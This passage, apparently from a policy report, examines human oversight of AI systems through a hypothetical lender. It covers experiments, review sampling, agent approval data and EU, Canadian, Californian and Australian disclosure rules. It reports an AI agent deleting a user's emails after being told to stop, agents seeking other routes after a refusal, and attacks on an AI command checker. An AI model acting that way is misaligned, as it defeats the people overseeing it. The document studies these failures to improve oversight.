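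Participants in this study had an unusually good excuse for following the AI. The four candidates were equally good, so no single shortlist was wrong, and a participant with a minute per CV could sensibly use the recommendation to break a tie. Each participant also saw only a few rounds, too few to notice a milder bias. But real recruiters face close calls too, and those who review one vacancy at a time are no more able to see the pattern. A person who checks the totals is much more likely to catch this kind of fault than one who approves individual cases.

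The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different pattern when it tested professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well. One group worked alone. A second had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

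Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. Participants who worked without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. But participants often did not follow the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

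The overseers thus failed to correct the model's bias, and they overruled the model so often that they lost the benefit of its accuracy. In the terms used above, d was low and f was high. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences, though those preferences influenced choices no more with AI than without it. The comparison of earnings may overstate how well the models did, because the researchers did not test them on people outside the data used to build them.

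The two experiments suggest that how closely people follow a system depends heavily on the task. The American participants were choosing between equally good candidates, so the recommendation decided their choice. The Europeans had just written down what they valued in an applicant, and had differences in age, income and education to weigh. The lender's officers are probably closer to the Europeans, so the lender should worry about officers spoiling good decisions as well as missing errors.

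### Averages over many experiments

The standard reference on people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. It reports differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was the stronger partner, while the pair tended to beat both when the person was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that, in the studies from 2022 and 2023, the review found no overall gain or loss compared with the better of the two alone.

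The same three researchers have since built a review that updates itself, with AI agents finding the papers and extracting the numbers. It covers only generative AI and hardly overlaps with the earlier set. By October 2026 it contained 420 papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports much the same pattern as before. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters measure the AI by itself. Results also vary widely between studies. People checked only 30 papers at each stage of the review, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

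These averages don't settle whether oversight works, because most of the experiments tested people who received advice while doing a task, rather than people who supervised a system doing it. The test is also demanding, since the person and the system together have to outperform whichever of them does better alone. Gaube and colleagues treat this as the most demanding of three standards for effective oversight. The other two are taking over when the system fails and detecting its inadequate outputs. For example, a loan officer who doesn't usually improve on a model's decisions might still notice that it has started refusing every applicant.

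Researchers also dispute whether the experiments gave people a fair chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 review included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical participant worked through 30 cases in a single session without finding out when the AI had been wrong. When people received explanations but no feedback, human–AI pairs did clearly worse than the better partner working alone (−0.31). When they received both, the estimate was positive (0.3), but its margin of error included zero.

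None of the experimenters varied the feedback, so the studies with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways. It's plausible that feedback helps, since it's hard to learn when to distrust an adviser whose mistakes are never revealed. But lending is a poor place to apply this idea, because officers get feedback only on the loans they approve, and the applicants who most need them to catch an error are the ones they rejected.

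### The argument that oversight rules do harm

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and related texts. Some restrict decisions made with no human involvement, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues from earlier evidence that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled risk scores that recommended release, and so detained more people, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

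Green's second argument is that if overseers do not fix a flawed algorithm, a rule that permits it as long as somebody oversees it makes it look safe without making it safe. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court also said the score had not changed the sentence in that case. Green replies that if a score may only inform sentences the judge would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to use it, and if it changes sentences, the judge's discretion has to make up for its faults. He thinks a court or agency that doubts an algorithm should improve it or stop using it.

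"Cannot" is too strong for the first argument. The dermatologists corrected about a third of CORA's errors, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. The evidence suggests that overseers catch some errors and add others, and nobody should assume that they reduce errors overall. Green also defines human oversight as judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism applies much more to the officer who signs each refusal than to a manager who monitors the totals and can withdraw the model. The second argument is harder to assess, because Green relies on court rulings and policy texts and does not show that agencies adopted worse algorithms because an oversight rule reassured them. I find his description of the incentive persuasive, but the size of its effect is unknown.

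Oversight rules may also change who takes the blame. Green says they make front-line staff the scapegoats for faults that senior officials and vendors built in. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, in 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after driving itself for just under 20 minutes. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its driver to take over only 0.2 seconds before the collision, which is too late for anyone to react. A driver who had watched the road throughout might have braked without the alert, but hardly anyone would have done so after 20 uneventful minutes. Overseers are easy to blame because there is nearly always something they could have done.

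The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) accepts part of this criticism. It warns that adding a human overseer does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and that organisations should not use one to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to remotely operated machines, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends commands back. A person in that loop controls the machine. A system that scores loan applications has no such loop, because the score goes out and nothing has to come back. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" has merely been informed. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when that person is only informed, and the paper compares its use in marketing to greenwashing. It advises anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect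 the human has and what evidence there is for it.

Banning the phrase would not achieve much. When carefully defined, it is useful for showing whether a decision can go ahead without a person. But it gives no information about d or f. *Humanwashing* calls for evidence, and that demand would be just as reasonable if vendors used a better metaphor. The paper does not measure how often organisations make empty claims of this kind.

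### Training, testing and proof

Of the two usual remedies, choosing better overseers and training them, training has been tested more, and the results are discouraging. Green cites a 2010 review which found that automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice, but that trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the damage without preventing it. In the American hiring experiment, people who took a test of unconscious bias before choosing candidates were up to 13% more likely to choose against racial stereotypes. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was.

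A trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is testing prompts shown to physicians while they work. It reminds them of the model's general accuracy and colour-codes each recommendation by confidence. The trial was recruiting 50 physicians in March 2026. Such colours can help only if the model's confidence falls when it is wrong.

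The selection of overseers has had less attention. In the American experiment, neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI explained who resisted the biased recommendations, so an employer can't choose overseers by their CVs alone. It would have to test how well candidates catch errors.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes how to test reviewers. The organisation takes cases it has already verified, plants known errors in some of them, and records how often reviewers catch the errors and how often they reject sound cases. The second figure matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. At the lender, this would mean mixing files with an error, such as a misread employment gap, into reviewers' usual work and removing them before any letter went out.

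The two rates together reveal something that neither shows alone, namely whether an officer is good at telling right from wrong decisions or merely quick to overrule. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of this ability, the sensitivity index:

sensitivity = z(d) − z(f)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For officers who correct 40% of errors and spoil 2% of right decisions, it comes to −0.25 + 2.05, or 1.80. Officers with that same ability could be more or less willing to overrule the model. Under the usual assumptions behind the index, the lender's month would then look like this:

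| Right decisions spoiled (f) | Wrong decisions corrected (d) | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 110 | 48 | 438 |
| 1% | 30% | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 2% | 40% | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 5% | 56% | 281 | 475 | 694 |

The officers do best when they overrule the model in fewer than 2% of cases. This is a problem for regulators because some official guidance, as Green notes, treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. Officers who overruled the model more often to look independent would leave applicants worse off, unless they also got better at spotting errors. Even at the best rate of overruling, officers with this level of ability remove only about an eighth of the errors, so the lender would gain more from giving them better information than from adjusting how often they disagree.

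Measuring f precisely takes many cases. If officers change 2% of right decisions to wrong ones, a test with 100 sound files will produce about two mistakes, and that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. The lender would need thousands of files to tell whether its officers' rate was above or below the break-even point of 2.1%, though far fewer to detect a rate well above it. A test with planted errors also covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought of. If half of the files in a test are faulty, officers will be more suspicious than on a normal day, when one in twenty is.

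Planting errors is an established method in other fields. Software testers plant faults, and nuclear reactor operators practise simulated emergencies every year. The experiment in Pakistan also used planted errors to study physicians. But Gan and Gan present their procedure for AI overseers as an unvalidated proposal, and no trial has shown that organisations using it make fewer errors.

One test would not be enough, because d can fall. In an observational study that Gan and Gan discuss, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after hospitals introduced AI to help detect growths. Changes in patients or effort may account for part of the drop. If doctors did lose skill, a hospital that tested them before introducing the AI would overestimate how well they could do when it failed. Reactor operators in the United States must work a minimum number of shifts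 each quarter to keep their active status, and Gan and Gan suggest a similar minimum of unaided checking for people who oversee AI. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers but does not specify how deployers should keep them competent.

The most demanding response is to require proof before deployment. Green would require a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved its case. While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, The Parliament Magazine published a narrower proposal that the Act require tests of human oversight.

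Nobody seems to have tested whether such a requirement leads to better decisions, and public approval makes more sense for a welfare agency than for a private lender. But the lender could gather the required evidence with an ordinary experiment. It could take a few thousand old applications that experienced staff have re-examined, and compare the decisions made by the model alone, by officers alone, and by officers using the model. This would take time and money and would not cover rare breakdowns, but it would show whether the officers were removing errors or adding them. The lender could not learn that from the officers' training certificates or from the number of times they had overruled the model.

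## Oversight of fast, large-scale and agentic systems

An experiment on old applications would show the lender how well its officers review a case, but not how many cases it has the staff to review. At five minutes each, 10,000 applications a month take about 833 hours, or six officers working 140 hours each. At thirty minutes each, they take 5,000 hours and 36 officers. A company whose model makes a million decisions a month would need about 600 people even at five minutes a case. The Australian proposal lets deployers review decisions afterwards where real-time checks are impractical, but they still have to choose which ones to review.

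### Thresholds and samples

The lender could have officers read only the cases above a certain level of risk, such as refused home loans. Suppose these make up 2,000 of the month's cases and contain 200 of the 500 errors. At thirty minutes each, reading them would take 1,000 hours instead of 5,000. The decisions containing the other 300 errors would go out unread, but most of those errors would probably do less harm, since a wrongly refused car loan is easier to put right than a lost house.

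Where to draw the line depends on what a review costs and what it prevents. If *p* is the chance that a decision is wrong, *d* again the share of errors that officers correct, *L* the harm an error does and *c* the cost of a review, then reading the case is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

If a review costs the lender $30 and officers correct 80% of errors, reviewing a decision where a mistake would do $300 of harm is justified only if the chance of error is above 12.5%. For a mistake that would do $20,000 of harm, the threshold is about 0.2%. These figures ignore correct decisions that officers wrongly change. The chance of error is also hard to estimate reliably, because the lender usually has to get it from the model, which may assign high confidence to wrong decisions.

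Carefully reading a random sample of 500 cases takes 250 hours and catches only about 25 errors, but it gives the lender an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If reviewers find 25 errors, the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%, and a rise to 10% would show up within a month. Faults that affect few people are harder to find this way. If 40 applicants a month have just returned from parental leave, the sample will include two of them on average, and none in about one month in eight.

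The lender can also check its threshold by sampling the cases below it. If officers read 400 of those 8,000 cases and find 15 errors, the lender is missing about 300 errors in total.

| What officers read | Cases | Hours a month | Errors in those cases | Errors nobody looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 5 minutes each | 10,000 | 833 | 500 | 0 |
| Everything, 30 minutes each | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 0 |
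| Refused home loans, 30 minutes each | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Random sample, 30 minutes each | 500 | 250 | 25 | 475 |
| Refused home loans plus a sample of the rest, 30 minutes each | 2,400 | 1,200 | 215 | 285 |

Officers will correct fewer errors than the fourth column shows, especially at five minutes a case.

### Alarms, delays and stop functions

Software can monitor the totals while people read individual files. If the lender normally refuses 20% of applicants, it should refuse about eight of the 40 people returning from parental leave. Chance alone would almost never produce 24 refusals, so an alarm on refusal rates would flag the group in the first month. The alarm works only if the lender records who took parental leave. It can't distinguish a fault from a real difference in applicants' finances, so someone still has to spend 12 hours reading the 24 files. Errors spread evenly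 across all applicants won't set off the alarm, and neither will a fault present since launch if the lender treats its early results as normal.

Delay is useful before a step that is hard to undo. The lender may never recover money it has paid to a fraudster, so it might send approvals at once but hold each payment for a day. The hold inconveniences honest borrowers, and it only helps if a person or an automated alarm checks the payment in the meantime.

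Deployers also need a way to stop the system, and need to know that it works. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. A proper stop function works even when the agent ignores instructions, for example by cutting off its access to the mailbox.

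When the lender stops its model, applications keep arriving. Officers working a total of 1,200 hours a month could decide fewer than a quarter of them by hand at thirty minutes each. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop a model that may be faulty. In a realistic test, the lender would switch the model off for a day, time how long the stop takes to work, and check whether applications are held safely and how quickly officers can clear them.

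### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government varies human involvement with the stakes. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it puts an automated system into use. The assessment places the system at one of four levels. After the April 2023 amendments, the main requirements were:

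| Level | Likely impact of a decision | Who may decide | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; often reversible and brief | The system alone | None | None |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system alone | Documentation | None |
| III | High; can be difficult to reverse | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
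| IV | Very high; often irreversible | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

At levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points where a human can intervene. The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. The main changes listed in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* concern transparency, the accountability of senior officials, and testing and monitoring. The list does not mention the rule on who makes the final decision.

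The directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign each decision. But the human-decision rule sets no minimum time per case, so a department with 10,000 level III decisions a month faces the same staffing problem as the lender and could meet the rule with hurried signatures. At the lower levels, a wrong $50 deduction is reversible, but only if somebody notices it, and a system can make the same deduction from 100,000 people. The directive partly addresses this by requiring departments to monitor outcomes at every level.

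### How people approve agents' actions

AI agents act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The lender's agent might request a missing payslip, update the file and write to the applicant within a minute. Much of the evidence on overseeing agents comes from programming, where agents commonly ask permission before they run a command.

Users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about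 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, in which another AI model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results when it made the automated check the default for most subscribers. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

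User review fails partly because approval requests do not always show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had switched on automatic approval and 31 in which the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code inside. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so blocking one command may not prevent the result the user objected to.

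Many developers who carefully review a coding agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice, and 43% among those who did not. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to expect warnings about risk to make people review more closely. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so many could not easily reconstruct those actions later.

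People do intervene when they see an agent going wrong. In the same survey, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. New users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, according to Anthropic usage data reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also more often let the agent run without asking for approval. These users seem to move from approving each step to watching the work, which suits mistakes that unfold slowly but not a command that deletes a database in a second.

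One remedy for reviewer fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the system referred every action to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it referred only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the same fatigue by hiding a harmful action among routine ones.

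The result follows from fatigue that Turan assumed and did not measure in people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, but they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even at the start, so fewer requests alone would not have made them good overseers. Asking people about something they can judge may help more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably matters of taste, but they show that users read the plans.

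### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that reacting to an agent's actions is not enough, however diligently people do it. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, answering her mail and arranging her meetings. Each refusal has a reasonable explanation, but over a week the agent mostly turns away students, because their requests tend to come at short notice. If she approved every message, she would lose the time the agent was meant to save. If she reviewed the pattern at the end of the week, the students would already have missed their supervision.

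Baum and colleagues propose that she exercise oversight before the agent starts, by writing a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first when they conflict
- the boundaries of what it may do, and with which data and people
- the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, such as her commitment to teaching
- the triggers that make it hand a matter back to her, for example when it has declined three students in a week.

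The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards she inspects what it did, looking for patterns as well as single mistakes, and revises the agenda. She doesn't have to foresee everything, because the inspections show her what she left out. But the agenda has to constrain the agent in practice, through its training or technical barriers such as a block on sending unpublished manuscripts. If developers cannot build an agent that follows such an agenda and leaves a readable record, Baum and colleagues think people should postpone high-risk uses. They consider the approach compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, since the triggers and a stop button still let people intervene.

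They discuss several objections themselves. An agenda and a file of inspection records can create an illusion of control, as a signature can. The work also takes time and attention, and an overseer without support will stop doing it properly. Luck matters too, because even a careful agenda may not cover the case that arises. They answer that the overseer must account for the harm whether or not she was at fault, while blame depends on whether she has a justification or an excuse. That identifies someone who owes the students an explanation but does not settle who compensates them.

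The account also covers only a single person directing one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work before it applied to an institution. This is a serious gap for regulation, because most deployers of high-risk AI are institutions. At the lender, the head of lending might want fast approvals while the compliance officer wants few risky ones, and somebody would have to settle the disagreement before either could write an agenda.

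Yan tested a simple form of advance limits on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. The group that set rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action.

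Most people who set rules avoided deciding in advance, and 114 of the group's 140 rules were "ask". When asked about the excessive actions, they approved two thirds, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Setting rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but it may also have made people feel protected when they were not.

The study was small, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended. Some of the "excessive" actions were also harmless. When the assistant asked 31 rule-setters whether it could call the airport to confirm a flight, all of them agreed. Nobody could inspect the results and revise the rules, which is how Baum and colleagues propose to improve a poor first draft. Still, setting limits in advance can't spare people later decisions if most of those limits tell the assistant to ask first.

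### Software for overseers

People who can't keep up with an AI system unaided need tools to oversee it. *Automated Decision-Making*, a summary of a submission to an Australian government consultation, compares officials who oversee AI to engineers, who check machined parts with precision instruments rather than by eye. It recommends that the government encourage companies to develop oversight tools by announcing that it intends to buy the best ones available.

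The comparison with a gauge is incomplete because an AI model that checks another AI model may well share its faults. A gauge does not share the faults of the machine that cut the part, and an engineer can test the gauge against a block of known length.

In Claude Code's automated check, both the agent and the checker are Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. In an early test, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An agent makes much the same mistake when it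 treats a vague request to tidy up as permission to delete.

A checker can look better than it is when it shares faults with the model it checks. Suppose the lender buys a second model that catches 80% of errors in tests, which should leave 100 of the month's 500 errors uncaught. If both models learned from the same loan records, and 100 of the errors come from a misreading they share, the checker misses those 100 and catches 80% of the other 400, leaving 180 uncaught. It would still score 80% on a test that left out the shared misreading.

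The lender can reduce the overlap by buying the checker from another developer, or by having it compare applications with payroll records that the first model was not given. The lender should also keep the random sample and have people read those cases without seeing either model's output. Reading 400 cases takes 200 hours a month, far less than full review, and would let the lender find out if the checker was missing more than its tests suggested.

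None of this makes unaided approval safer. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A developer can also correct a checker's weakness for every user at once. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment with the testers suggests that people should set aside time for this review rather than rely on a permission request in the middle of other work.

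## Telling people that AI is being used

The oversight described so far takes place inside an organisation or between a developer and its customers, so a loan applicant does not see it. She learns that AI played a part in the decision to refuse her loan only if somebody tells her. Guardrail 6 and its counterparts abroad cover three kinds of notice: that people are dealing with an AI system, that AI helps decide something about them, and that AI made what they are reading, watching or hearing.

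The lender might owe all three disclosures, because its chatbot answers questions, its model scores applications, and its marketing department might publish a realistic AI-generated video of a fictional borrower.

| Notice | Rule | Who gives it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are dealing with an AI | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Developer, through the system's design | People who interact with the system | By the first interaction |
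| AI helps decide about you | EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer | The person the decision concerns | No time stated |
| AI helps decide about you | California's privacy rules | Deployer | Consumers, including employees | Before use |
| AI helps decide about you | Australian Privacy Principles 1.7 to 1.9 | Deployer | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | Permanently available |
| AI made this | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Developer, by marking the file or text | Software that looks for the mark | When the system produces the content |
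| AI made this | EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer, by a visible or audible label | The audience | By the first exposure |

### "You are dealing with an AI"

Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026. It makes the developer responsible because the notice has to be part of the product. A lender that has a chatbot built and launches it under its own name counts as the developer, so it can't leave the notice to its contractor. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain its reading of the article but do not bind the courts.

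The Act does not prescribe any wording. The Commission suggests "You are interacting with an AI system" on a screen and "This is an AI-powered assistant" at the start of a phone call. It rejects several other signals when used on their own: a clause in the terms and conditions; the word "assistant", which could describe a person; "Services on this website use AI", which does not identify the services; and "this system uses LLMs", which does not make clear that no human is answering.

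One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more easily misled, such as in financial advice and complaints handling, so the lender's chatbot may well need them. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever somebody asks.

Developers may omit the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant member of the likely audience would find it obvious that AI is being used. The Commission wants there to be almost no doubt about this. A coding assistant sold only to professional programmers can go without the notice, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public needs one, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

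If an employee uses AI to draft replies and then properly reviews and sends them, the customer is dealing with the employee, so this article does not require a notice. The Commission adds that the duty to notify still applies when human review is merely possible. The distinction is sensible but hard to check from outside, since a reply that someone read carefully looks the same as one forwarded unread.

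AI agents have to disclose both that they are artificial and whom they act for. If the lender's agent emails an applicant's employer to confirm a salary, the payroll clerk who receives the message should learn whose agent it is. She is interacting with the agent, even though she is neither a customer of the lender nor an applicant. Where a developer can't predict whether its agent will interact with people, the Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is artificial wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

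The scoring model itself falls outside Article 50(1). The Commission excludes decision-support systems that run in the background, where the user sees an output but can't interact with the system. The applicant doesn't interact with the model either, so a duty to tell her about it has to come from another rule.

### "AI helps decide about you"

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of listed high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or assist in making them, to inform those people that they are subject to the system's use. Because the duty includes systems that only assist, it covers cases where an officer signs a refusal after seeing a score. Like the oversight rules in Article 14, this duty will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

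The paragraph does not specify the wording of the notice or a deadline for giving it. Under a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, deployers should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the person's right to an explanation. The lender could argue that a line in the refusal letter is early enough, but an earlier notice would be more useful to the applicant because she could correct her employment record before the model uses it. The European Commission lets organisations combine this notice with the one for chatbots.

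Employers have a stricter deadline. Under Article 26(7), they must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If the lender wanted software to rank its loan officers for promotion, it would have to tell the officers and their representatives first.

California also requires advance notice. On 24 July 2025, its privacy regulator approved rules on automated decisions. The law firm Fisher Phillips lists notices before use and a right to opt out among the main obligations in *New California regs will impact your AI and privacy policies*. The notice must explain the technology's purpose, according to the National Law Review, and businesses must give it to employees as well as customers. The final rules also require businesses to describe how the system works and how to opt out or, in some cases, appeal. Businesses that already use such technology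 for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

But California's duty to give notice covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business does not have to give notice if a person knows how to interpret the output, weighs it with other information and has authority to change the decision. A draft that the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) dates to November 2024 also covered systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that test. The final rule gives lenders in California a useful incentive to employ competent reviewers, but a lender can also avoid the notice by falsely claiming to have one. Many loan applications fall outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers.

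Australia kept the test that California abandoned. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must put information about certain computer-made decisions in their privacy policies. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, sets out three conditions in the OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information*:

- The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
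- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect an individual's rights or interests, for better or worse.
- The program uses personal information about that individual.

If all three hold, the policy must state what kinds of personal information the program uses, and what kinds of decisions it makes alone or contributes to. For the lender, two sentences might be enough: "We use a computer program to score loan applications from applicants' income, employment and repayment history. Our loan officers consider the score when they decide."

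When a human reviews a system's output, whether the organisation has to disclose the system depends on the phrase "substantially and directly related". The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation document on automated decision-making, explains that "substantially" means a key factor in facilitating the human's decision. Its example is a spreadsheet that scores calls to a domestic violence hotline. If staff rely mainly on the score to choose whom to call first, the organisation has to disclose it. If the spreadsheet only turns birth dates into ages, the link to the decision is direct but not substantial. The paper left open a harder case, in which staff at an aged-care agency make every eligibility decision themselves after a chatbot summarises the file and recommends an answer.

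The regulator published its final guidance in September 2026, along with a statement, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (OAIC, 2026). A decision can still fall under the duty when a human is involved, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, which summarises the guidance. Whether it does depends on how far the person relies on the program's output, whether they can override it, and how closely the program is built into the work. On that approach, the aged-care chatbot and the lender's score would very probably both be covered.

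How significant a decision is also depends on who it affects. The OAIC gives the example of a rideshare company whose software suspends customers' accounts. Most customers would be annoyed, but someone who relies on the service to reach medical appointments could suffer badly. A company that thinks only of its average customer may miss decisions it has to disclose.

The rule sets strict requirements only for the document. The OAIC acknowledges that the rule gives people no individual notice, no right to further information and no right to contest the decision. Western Australia requires more of the bodies its own privacy law covers. Since 1 July 2026, they have had to notify individuals of significant automated decisions, explain the system on request and let people ask for human intervention.

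The regulator has started inspecting privacy policies, which are easy to check. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) reports that it reviewed about 60 organisations in 2026 and found that a significant proportion did not comply. A policy that lacks required content can bring a penalty of up to A$66,000, even if nobody complained or suffered harm. On 3 December 2026 the OAIC (2026) announced the first use of its powers to issue infringement and compliance notices, and the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) expects the same powers to cover the new duty. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* notes that the duty applies to decisions made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

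So a lender can comply in full without telling a refused applicant that software scored her. The Law Council of Australia's *ADM Transparency Obligation* argues that government should notify every individual affected by an administrative decision that made significant use of automation. The case is just as strong for lenders, which already write to everyone they refuse and would only need to add a paragraph.

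### "AI made this"

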